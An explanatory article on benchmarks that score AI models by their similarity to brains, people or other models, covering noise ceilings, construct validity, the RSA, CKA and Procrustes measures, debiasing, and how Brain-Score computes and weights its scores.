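# Benchmarks that score AI models by similarity to a reference system

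## What it means to score a model by similarity

An AI benchmark is a fixed test that researchers run on many models to compare them. Most benchmarks measure task success, scoring a model by the share of answers it gets right. Others score a model by its similarity to a reference system, which may be a brain, a group of people or another AI model. Researchers give both systems the same inputs and compute a similarity score, which measures how closely the two correspond. This score doesn't depend on correct answers, so it can be high when both systems are wrong.

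Neuroscientists build similarity benchmarks to find models of the brain. A network whose internal activity tracks recordings from the visual cortex is at least a candidate. Researchers who want language models to stand in for survey respondents or experimental participants need to know whether the models answer as those people would. Engineers who compress a large model, or train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", need to check how closely the new model matches the original. Some researchers also hope that similarity to humans can help measure or improve value alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts in accord with human values or intentions.

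The word "alignment" can be confusing here because much of the literature uses it to mean similarity itself. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way throughout its survey of the field. In this sense, a network can be well aligned with the visual cortex without having any values.

A ten-item test can illustrate the difference between similarity and task success. The reference, such as a person, gets items 1 to 8 right and the last two wrong.

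| System | Items right | Accuracy | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 to 8 | 80% | |
| Model A | 1 to 8 | 80% | 100% |
| Model B | 3 to 10 | 80% | 60% |
| Model C | 1 to 10 | 100% | 80% |

A and B tie on task success but differ about as much as they can in similarity to the reference. B fails items 1 and 2, where the reference succeeds, and succeeds on items 9 and 10, where the reference fails. They therefore agree on six items in ten, the minimum possible for two systems that are each 80% accurate. Two such systems would agree on 68% of items on average if their errors were independent, so raw agreement needs a correction for chance before it can be interpreted. Model C is the best at the task but matches the reference less well than A does. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work with a similar result for real models, in which object-recognition models that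 perform better often match human judgments worse.

### The parts of a similarity benchmark

Whoever builds a benchmark of this type has to choose a reference system, a set of inputs, what to read out, a similarity measure, a noise ceiling and a rule for averaging, and these choices affect the score.

When a benchmark uses "the human brain" as its reference, the reference is in practice a set of brain recordings from particular people. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with the visual cortex of ten people who had watched about a thousand three-second video clips. The choice of inputs matters just as much. In natural photographs, an object's shape and surface texture go together, so a network that recognises cats by their fur will look similar to a person who recognises them by their outline. The two will differ only on images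 where outline and fur conflict. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore recommend mixing natural inputs with controlled ones.

The researcher then chooses a readout, which is the data to compare between the two systems. Comparing outputs, such as choices, errors or answer probabilities, measures behavioural similarity, while comparing the internal activity that the same inputs evoke measures representational similarity. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, explain why the two need different mathematics. When an image classifier receives N inputs, its outputs form a table with N rows and one column per class. If the third column means "dog" in both systems, it can be compared directly, and so can the other columns. Internal activity also forms a table, with one column per unit, but the columns don't correspond between networks because the order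 of units is arbitrary and the number of units may differ. A representational measure therefore has to ignore some differences, including the order of the units and usually a rotation of the whole pattern. Choosing which differences to ignore is a judgment about what counts as "the same".

If two systems give different outputs, something inside them must differ, either the internal activity or the step that turns it into an output. Matching outputs, however, imply very little about whether the systems are alike inside. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by quite different procedures.

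The similarity measure turns the two tables into a number. One common measure is neural predictivity. Researchers fit a weighted sum of the model's units to each recorded brain signal, then test the fit on inputs they didn't use for fitting. Another is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances between inputs in one system with the distances between the same inputs in the other. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Höfling and colleagues used linear prediction, the best models matched people's brains about as well as other people's brains did, or better, in almost every region. With RSA, they saw no such sign that the models had reached the top of the scale.

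### Noise ceilings

Two recordings of a person's response to the same photograph will differ. Part of any recording is noise that no model of the stimulus could predict, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could get given the noise in the reference data.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard account. Each recording is the sum of a signal, which the stimulus evokes every time, and noise, which changes from one presentation to the next. Write σ_s² for the variance of the signal, σ_η² for the variance of the noise and n for the number of presentations that go into the average. A model that predicted the signal perfectly would correlate with the averaged recording at

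$$NC = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

Suppose the noise variance is nine times the signal variance. With a single presentation the ceiling is √(1/10), or about 0.32, and a model that scores 0.3 has captured nearly everything there is to capture. Average 36 presentations and the ceiling climbs to about 0.89. A score of 0.3 is now a third of what is available, and the model is poor. (It would have to be a different model. The one that scored 0.3 on single presentations would score about 0.85 on the averages.)

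Researchers can't observe the signal without noise, so they estimate the ceiling from the data. In the split-half method, they randomly divide the repeated presentations into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages. Each half is noisier than the full average, so a standard correction converts a correlation of r between the halves to 2r/(1 + r). If r is 0.6, the result is 0.75. This is the share of *variance* that a perfect model could explain. The highest *correlation* it could reach is the square root, about 0.87, but people often skip this last step and treat 0.75 as the highest correlation. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree et al., 2025) reviewed the literature and found that this mistaken reading was the most common one. It makes a model that correlates with the data at 0.6 appear to reach 80% of the ceiling, when the true figure is 69%.

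Repeats are not always available. In the experiment behind *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), no participant saw the same stimulus more than once, so the researchers estimated the ceiling from how closely different participants agreed. Human judgments call for similar treatment. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), each model made the same prediction for everyone who had ranked the same pairs of faces. Because people disagreed, even an ideal model could not match them all. For an upper bound on the ceiling, the researchers averaged all the participants' rankings and scored that average as though it were a model. The average includes the person being predicted, which raises the figure, so they left that person out to get a lower bound.

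A ceiling supports only fairly modest conclusions. If the best model falls short of it, a better model may exist. If the best model reaches a low ceiling, the experiment probably needs better data, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) points out. The data cannot reject a model at the ceiling, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) notes that more data would be needed to expose whatever shortcomings remain.

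Ceilings based on agreement between people can also be too low, a problem Maier and colleagues analyze in detail. Different brains seem to mix much the same underlying responses in different proportions. Researchers usually fit a predictive model to each person separately, so the model can capture that person's mixture, but the average of everyone else's responses cannot. Any score divided by the estimated ceiling is then too high, which may be why papers frequently report models that score above the ceiling. Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, with a maximum of 1. A raw score of 0.3 against an estimated ceiling of 0.4 would be reported as "somewhere from 0.3 to 0.75" rather than "75% of the ceiling".

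Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, want researchers to also report how closely one brain matches another under the same measure. That score is typically lower than a ceiling based on repeated measurements of one person, so models look better against it. On some common recordings from macaque visual cortex and some human brain scans, models already predict brain responses about 90% as well as another individual's brain does. Feather and colleagues take this as a reason to look for harder datasets.

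The rule for averaging can also change a result. A recording covers hundreds of sites, and the usual procedure, as Maier and colleagues describe it, is to divide each site's score by that site's ceiling and then take the mean. Suppose a model scores 0.1 against a ceiling of 0.2 at one site, and 0.8 against a ceiling of 0.8 at another. The mean of the two ratios is 0.75, but averaging the scores and the ceilings before dividing gives 0.9. Feather and colleagues prefer the median across sites, because a few extreme sites can shift the mean. Platforms such as Brain-Score, which ranks models against many sets of recordings, then average again across datasets.

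### Three claims from one number

Suppose a language model's internal activity predicts brain recordings from people listening to a story, and the score is close to the ceiling. Readers tend to draw one of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the model predicts the brain, that it represents language in the same way as the brain, or that it computes in the same way.

Prediction is the easiest to establish, since a good score on inputs not used for fitting is already evidence for it. But a model may predict well for an uninteresting reason. In natural speech, word onsets, loudness, position in the sentence and word frequency all vary together, and a model feature that tracks any of them will predict some brain activity. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, tested for this by comparing real model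 features with substitutes, such as random features of the same size and features from text with its words shuffled. Positive predictions were widespread, but only 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and metric beat both the simple stimulus properties and the strongest substitute.

Two systems represent inputs in the same way only if the overall arrangement matches, so that inputs close together in one system are also close together in the other. A fitted prediction does not guarantee this, because the fit can use the few directions in the model's activity that help and ignore the rest. It also does not guarantee that the systems compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. It found that how well one network's hidden activity predicted another's depended mainly on whether that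 activity was specific to a task. Whether the two networks computed the same function made only a slight difference on average.

The claim about computation is the strongest, and a table of activity cannot settle it, because the table records what happened without showing what the system used. Interventions give better evidence. Jia removed candidate quantities from the model's features to see whether prediction got selectively worse. It often got worse, but not selectively enough to meet the study's criterion. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a fitted linear layer, and checked whether the hybrid could still do the task. It often could, but standard similarity indices did not reliably predict how well a hybrid performed.

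Prediction can still be useful. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a model used as a tool, which may only need to predict accurately, from a model meant to explain how the visual cortex works. The distinction matters because, in their own results, models with different architectures, training data and objectives were effectively tied in most brain regions. These models can hardly all be the right account of the computation, even if they all predict well.

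### Construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score gives evidence for claims about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces this concern to a 1955 paper on psychological testing by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held that a test needs this kind of validation whenever people interpret it as measuring an attribute they cannot measure directly. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives an example of a failure. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

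A similarity benchmark needs evidence that a model that "agrees with these recordings" is "brain-like", or that one that "answers like these participants" is "human-like". This need is easy to miss because agreement with the reference data can be measured directly, which makes the score look solid. One test is whether different measures produce similar rankings. If two measures both capture brain-likeness, they should rank models in roughly the same order, but Höfling and colleagues cite studies in which they do not.

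The gap can widen once people optimise the score. A proxy may track its target reasonably well among models that nobody tuned for it, then stop tracking it under optimisation, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the target. In the ten-item example, a model could memorise the reference's results, including the failures on items 9 and 10. It would reach 100% agreement, but that score would give no information about item 11. New test items would expose memorisation, but they would not expose a model that had learned a shallow regularity shared by the old and new items.

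Training for similarity is also a normal part of the field. Muttenthaler and colleagues list increasing the match between two systems as one of the field's three main aims, along with measuring the match and finding a common space for the two. This training sometimes works. In one study they describe, Khosla and Wehbe trained image networks to predict scans of people's higher visual areas, and the networks came to classify images and judge similarity much as people do. Because the training had not targeted those behaviours, they are better evidence that it worked than a higher prediction score would have been.

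## How two sets of internal activity are compared

Suppose researchers show the same n inputs to a brain and a model. They record the brain's responses in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron, voxel or electrode. They record the model's activity in a matrix Y, with the same rows and one column per unit. Before comparing the matrices, they subtract each column's mean so that only variation across inputs counts. Every formula below assumes this step.

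The measures differ mainly in which changes to a matrix leave the score unchanged. A rotation, which here includes reflections and reorderings of the units, replaces Y with YQ, where QᵀQ = I. It preserves every distance between inputs. A general invertible linear map replaces Y with YA and can stretch some directions while shrinking others. It loses no information, because multiplying by the inverse of A recovers Y, but inputs that were far apart may end up close together.

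One small example can illustrate all the measures. The reference system has two neurons, and the inputs are four images. The first neuron's responses to the images are 3, 3, −3 and −3, and the second's are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The two neurons are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. The model has a single unit with responses 3, 3, −3 and −3, so it matches the first neuron exactly and captures none of the second neuron's activity.

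### Regression

Neural predictivity gets its weighted sums from linear regression. The score is the share of the reference's variance that the sums reproduce:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

B holds the weights, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, the squared entries of X add up to 40. The best fit reproduces the first neuron's responses exactly but captures none of the second's. The second neuron's squared responses add up to 4, so R² is 1 − 4/40 = 0.90.

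That figure pools the variance of both neurons. Scoring each neuron separately and averaging the scores gives 0.50, because one neuron scores 1 and the other 0. If two electrodes had instead recorded the sum and the difference of the two neurons, each electrode would score 0.90 and so would their average, even though the recordings would contain the same information.

Regression is also asymmetric. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that swapping the two systems gives a different R². In this example, the two neurons predict the model's unit perfectly, so the reverse R² is 1.

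Applying any invertible linear map to the model's activity does not change R², because the regression weights can undo the map. Rotating the reference activity, or scaling all of it by the same factor, also leaves R² unchanged. But stretching only one dimension of the reference can change R², because it changes that dimension's share of the total variance.

This tolerance has a cost. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent units as inputs. For regression that score is 1, since with so many units some set of weights will fit anything, including noise. Researchers therefore test the fit on inputs they held out, and they usually add a penalty on large weights, a method known as ridge regression:

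$$\min_B \; \lVert X - YB\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B\rVert^2$$

Höfling and colleagues, for instance, used cross-validation to choose the penalty strength λ from 19 values between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁹. The penalty makes the score depend on the scale of the model's units, because a unit that barely varies needs a large weight to contribute much to the prediction, and large weights are penalized. Rotating the model's activity still leaves a ridge score unchanged, but other invertible linear maps can now change it.

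### Representational similarity analysis

RSA avoids matching units altogether. It correlates the distances between inputs in one system with those in the other:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(d_X(i,j),\; d_Y(i,j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* used a typical method. It compared activity for 180 concepts, which form 16,110 pairs. The distance between two concepts was 1 minus the correlation between their activity patterns. The final score was the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, which uses only the order of the distances. Höfling and colleagues used the same distance measure but calculated the final score with a Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the distances.

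That last choice can matter a good deal. In the four-image example (with ordinary Euclidean distance, since correlating patterns across one or two units is meaningless), the distances are:

| Pairs of images | Distance in the reference | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 6.3 | 6 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns, counting each pair once, is 0.998. The Spearman correlation is lower, at 0.87, because it uses ranks. In a ranking, the small step from 6 to 6.3 counts as much as the big step from 2 to 6, and the small step is missing from the model's values.

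RSA is symmetric, so the score is the same whichever system is the reference. With Euclidean distance, rotating or uniformly scaling either system's activity doesn't change the score, but stretching it unevenly does. With correlation distance, rotation can also change the score, because this measure subtracts each input's average across units, and rotation can change that average.

### Linear CKA

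Centered kernel alignment also compares tables of pairs, but the entries are dot products instead of distances. The table for the reference is K = XXᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the responses to inputs i and j. This entry is large and positive when the two inputs evoke similar patterns. A rotation Q does not change the table, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, but an uneven stretch A changes it to XAAᵀXᵀ.

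The model's table is L = YYᵀ. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

The second form, which Kornblith and colleagues derive, is easier to compute by hand. Dividing everything by the number of images makes the entries variances and covariances, and the numerator is 9² = 81. XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so its norm is √82, and the norm of YᵀY is 9. CKA is 81/(9√82), or 0.994. Scaling X or Y uniformly doesn't change CKA, because the formula divides by the norms. Swapping X and Y doesn't change it either.

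CKA and RSA become formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, as the neuroscientist Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. For the equivalence to hold, the researcher must use squared Euclidean distances, subtract the row and column means from each table of distances, and compare the centred tables by cosine similarity. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) confirmed the equivalence numerically and found that without the centring, a high score on one measure is a poor predictor of the score on the other.

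CKA can also be interpreted in terms of what a downstream system could extract. Suppose a linear readout is trained on each system for the same random target, with a penalty on large weights, and this is repeated for many unrelated targets. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that linear CKA is the average agreement between the two readouts, normalised to lie between 0 and 1.

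### Procrustes similarity

Procrustes similarity puts one set of activity patterns on top of the other. If the systems have different numbers of units, researchers can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. They then look for the rotation Q that brings YQ as close as possible to X. The cosine form of the score is

$$\cos\theta = \max_Q \frac{\langle X, YQ\rangle}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert}$$

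where ⟨X, YQ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖·‖₍*₎ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. No search is necessary, since researchers can build the best rotation directly from the singular vectors of XᵀY. The measure is symmetric, and only rotation and uniform scaling leave it untouched.

In the example, the model's unit already coincides with the first neuron. The numerator is 9 and the norms are √10 and 3, so the cosine is 9/(3√10), or 0.949, and the angle θ is 18.4 degrees. The angular form rescales this angle so that 0 degrees scores 1 and 90 degrees scores 0, which gives 1 − 18.4/90 = 0.80.

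Williams and colleagues recommend the angle because it obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do. If two models are each within 10 degrees of a brain, they are within 20 degrees of each other. Raw CKA doesn't have this property, though its angular form does. The property is useful for clustering many systems or drawing a map of them.

### Why CKA hides the missing dimension

The same model, compared with the same reference, scored 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The scores differ because the measures weight the missing neuron differently.

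Write λ for the variance of each independent dimension of the reference. When a model reproduces some dimensions perfectly and lacks the rest, the formulas reduce to

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda}, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda}}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda^2}}$$

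CKA squares the variances, because a dot product already contains each dimension's variance and comparing two tables of dot products multiplies those variances together. A ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1, so a neuron with a tenth of the total variance has only 1/82 of the weight. CKA then takes a square root, which shrinks the loss in score further, to about 0.006. The cosine form of Procrustes also takes a square root, but of the unsquared variances. The angular form of Procrustes is the most sensitive here, because near a perfect match a small drop in the cosine corresponds to a large change in angle.

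The gap between CKA and the other two scores widens when the reference has many low-variance dimensions. For example, if a reference has one dimension with variance 9 and nine with variance 1, a model that has only the first dimension misses half of the variance and nine of the ten dimensions. Its R² and angular Procrustes score are both 0.50, but its CKA is 0.95.

Cloos and colleagues checked this weighting on five sets of monkey recordings. They replaced one dimension at a time with noise of equal variance and compared the altered recording with the original. CKA fell in proportion to the square of that dimension's variance, as the theory predicts, while the cosine form of Procrustes fell in proportion to the variance itself. Giving small dimensions so little weight can be a problem because they are not always noise. In some of these recordings, several dimensions were needed to decode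 what the monkey's task was about.

### Chance similarity and debiased CKA

The example has two neurons and no noise. Brain scans often have far more voxels than stimuli, and ordinary CKA is then high even for unrelated data.

The trouble comes from the diagonal of each table, which holds the dot product of each input with itself and is therefore always positive. For random data, the products between different inputs are positive or negative by chance, and they become small next to the diagonal as the number of units grows. Both tables then approach the identity matrix, whatever the data, so the match between them approaches a perfect one.

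Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices with n inputs and with p and q units. It simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1}\cdot\frac{q}{q+n+1}}$$

With 1,000 inputs and 100 units in each set, the score expected by chance is about 0.09. It rises to 0.50 with 1,000 units in each set and to 0.91 with 10,000. If a researcher compares one brain region with successive layers of a network, the score could therefore rise simply because the layers get wider.

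Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out. Let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of row i in the two tables, without the diagonal entries, and let k and l be the totals of those sums. The corrected overlap is

$$S(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij} + \frac{k\,l}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right]$$

and debiased CKA is S(K,L)/√(S(K,K)·S(L,L)). The first term is the old overlap minus the products of inputs with themselves. The other two terms do the centring again, because ordinary centring would mix the diagonal back in. For unrelated data the result hovers around zero, and it can be slightly negative.

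Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the scans so that a network's response to one image was paired with a brain's response to another. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled scans and small but positive for many brain regions in the correct order. Only debiased CKA showed the familiar pattern in which early visual areas best match early network layers. For magnetic recordings (MEG) of people viewing a larger set of images, debiased CKA showed no similarity, while ordinary CKA was equal for real and shuffled data.

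Debiased CKA corrects the upward bias from using too few inputs, but not the downward bias from recording too few neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is too low on average when a recording includes only a sample of the neurons, and that the shortfall grows with the number of dimensions in the underlying activity. For two identical systems with 300 equally strong dimensions and 200 neurons recorded from each, the true CKA is 1, but the paper's approximation puts the debiased score at about 0.40. The paper's estimator also leaves out the product of each neuron with itself, which removes most of the error.

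Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. They propose the squared distance between the two centred tables, without CKA's normalisation, because it does have an unbiased estimator. The variance of that estimator shrinks as inputs and neurons are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the space of inputs is.

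A more general remedy, from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), is to shuffle the inputs of one system 200 times, treat the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed as the new zero, and rescale so that a perfect match stays at 1. The procedure works for any measure, including Procrustes, which has the same problem with wide layers. It can also correct for the common practice of reporting the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs.

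Researchers applied a correction to similarity scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. Earlier work had reported that such pairs grow more similar as the language model becomes more capable. After the correction, the correlation between capability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes. It stayed near 0.85 for a measure that only counts how many nearest neighbours an input shares across the two systems.

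### Rankings that depend on the measure

The measures differ in more than scale, so a benchmark's ranking can depend on which one it uses, even without noise. A second model for the four-image example shows this. It has one unit for each of the reference's two neurons and contains everything the reference contains, but the first neuron is scaled down to the size of the second, so both units have variance 1.

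| Measure | Copies the first neuron only | Has both neurons at equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression R² | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.998 | 0.56 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes, cosine | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Procrustes, angular | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Regression ranks the second model first because the regression weights can undo the scaling. Spearman RSA produces a tie, and all the other measures rank the model that lacks a neuron first.

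Measures also conflict on real data. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks, with three architectures and three activation functions, on tasks that monkeys had performed, and compared them with recordings from two areas of the monkeys' frontal cortex. Which networks were most similar to the recordings depended on the measure, and so did whether the networks beat a crude baseline, made by averaging the recordings over all experimental conditions so that only the time course remained. But different measures sometimes give the same result. In the comparison of 47 vision models by Höfling and colleagues, a family of video models called V-JEPA 2 ranked first overall under both regression and RSA.

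It is hard to know which measure is right because there is little to check them against. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that a decade of debate remains unresolved because researchers can compare a measure with other measures or test its stability, but have no external standard for a good similarity score.

A similarity measure can be partly tested on cases where the right answer seems obvious. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA found that layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression found it 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that CKA is good at matching layers, but weaker evidence that it is a good test of brain-likeness. The other measures also did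 reasonably well on transformers, another type of network.

*Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) extends the idea to brains, where a good measure should group recordings of the same area across people and keep different areas apart. By this standard, measures of geometry and of the tuning of single units did better than measures of the information a linear readout can extract, because different areas and different models share much of that information. This is a reason to expect high regression scores even from models that otherwise have little in common.

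Cloos and colleagues say that choosing a measure means committing to a view of what matters in the two systems. The main choice is whether stretching should count as a difference, and Kornblith and colleagues give arguments for both answers. If a layer's activity changes from Y to YA, the next layer can multiply its weights by the inverse of A and produce the same output, which suggests that the stretch is irrelevant. But networks learn first along directions with large variance, and copies trained from different starting weights end up with similar large components. On this view, scale is part of what the network has learned, so a measure that ignores it leaves out some of what was learned.

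A researcher who uses regression assumes that any information a linear readout can find matters, however faint it is in the model, though a ridge penalty gives faint signals less weight. One who uses CKA assumes that the few directions that vary most matter most. Procrustes is stricter because it requires the whole shape to match. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance implies similar linear readouts on average, but the converse holds only when the activity has few effective dimensions.

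Williams, writing in The Transmitter, advises reporting several measures. These should be measures that can give different results. CKA and a suitably centred RSA, for example, are the same calculation, so agreement between them adds no evidence.

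## Brain recordings as the reference for vision models

When a monkey sees a picture, activity passes through a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons near the start respond to simple features such as edges, while those in IT respond to objects. In 2013 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained on tasks such as object recognition responded to images much as IT neurons do. A network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons' responses better than one trained directly to predict those responses. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) describe the subsequent hope that continued improvements in object recognition would produce better models of the brain as a by-product.

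*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) introduced a public platform to track whether this was happening. Anyone can submit an image network, and the platform scores it against brain recordings and human choices. The project assumed that the networks that function most like the brain will also contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. Most later arguments about Brain-Score concern that assumption.

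### How Brain-Score computes a score

Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) describe an early version in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*. The neural data came from two macaques with electrodes at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The monkeys looked at 2,560 grey images, each showing one object at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated natural background. There were 64 objects, eight from each of eight categories such as faces, cars and tables. Each image appeared about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time, and the researchers averaged each site's firing rate from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image came on.

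To score a network on IT, researchers give it the same images and record the activity of a layer. They compress this activity to 1,000 dimensions and fit a linear map from it to the responses at each recording site. They use partial least squares, a form of regression that first reduces the predictors to a few combinations (25 here) that vary with the target. They fit the map on 90% of the images, predict the site's responses to the other 10%, and repeat this ten times so that every image is held out once. The layer's score is the median correlation across sites between predicted and actual responses, and the network's score is that of its best layer.

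Very deep networks have many chances to score well because researchers can choose which layer to compare with each brain area. Kubilius and colleagues avoided this choice in CORnet-S, a small network whose four blocks were assigned to V1, V2, V4 and IT from the outset. They still relied on the benchmark in developing it, trying hundreds of architectures before settling on this one and stopping its training when its Brain-Score was highest.

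The 2019 scores were raw correlations, but the platform has since scaled scores by a noise ceiling. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) uses a typical correction on the same IT sites, dividing the raw correlation by the geometric mean of two split-half reliabilities and squaring the result. For example, a raw correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gives a corrected correlation of 0.6/√0.72, or about 0.71. Its square is 0.5, so the model explains 50% of the explainable variance.

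For the behavioural part, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. To get comparable answers from a network, researchers train a simple classifier on its last layer before the output, using other images, and convert the classifier's probabilities into an expected accuracy for each image and each wrong alternative. They then subtract the average for each pair of objects, which leaves a measure of, for example, how much easier one picture of a dog is to mistake for a bear than dog pictures usually are. The score is the correlation between people and the network on this measure. A network that never makes a mistake can't get a perfect score, because people make mistakes.

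The fourth part scored timing. Some images take longer than others to become recognisable from IT activity, and a model scored well if the same images took it longer. Most image networks process an image in a single pass and have no time course, so they scored zero on this part. The overall Brain-Score was the plain mean of the four parts. The last column below gives the score recalculated without timing.

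| Network | V4 | IT | Timing | Behaviour | Brain-Score | Mean without timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-S | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.25 | 0.382 | 0.471 | 0.544 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.412 | 0.549 |
| ResNet-101 v2 | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0 | 0.389 | 0.407 | 0.542 |
| PNASNet Large | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.351 | 0.396 | 0.528 |
| AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.366 | 0.488 |

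CORnet-S led by a wide margin, but its entire lead came from the timing test. Without that test, DenseNet-169 scores slightly higher. The test is defensible because real neurons have a time course, but readers can't tell from the overall score alone that it decided the ranking.

Kubilius and colleagues also compared models' IT scores with their scores on new recordings. The correlation was 0.87 when new monkeys saw the same kind of images, and 0.57 when the images were also very different. So the ranking reflects more than the peculiarities of the two original monkeys, although it depends a good deal on the images.

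### Behaviour dominates the average

AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, predicts responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT) about as well as the much deeper ResNet-101. Across the 25 networks that Kubilius and colleagues tested, IT scores ranged only from 0.54 to 0.61, while behavioural scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. A benchmark that averages the two scores therefore ranks these networks mainly by behaviour.

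This was still happening after Brain-Score had added V1 and V2 and grown to about 50 metrics. Its overall score averaged one neural score and one behavioural score. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that behaviour explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score and neural predictivity only 33.33%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because models that score well on behaviour tend to score somewhat better on neural predictivity too. If each percentage is a squared correlation with the overall score, the behavioural scores must have been nearly four times as spread out as the neural ones. The top two models on the leaderboard ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores.

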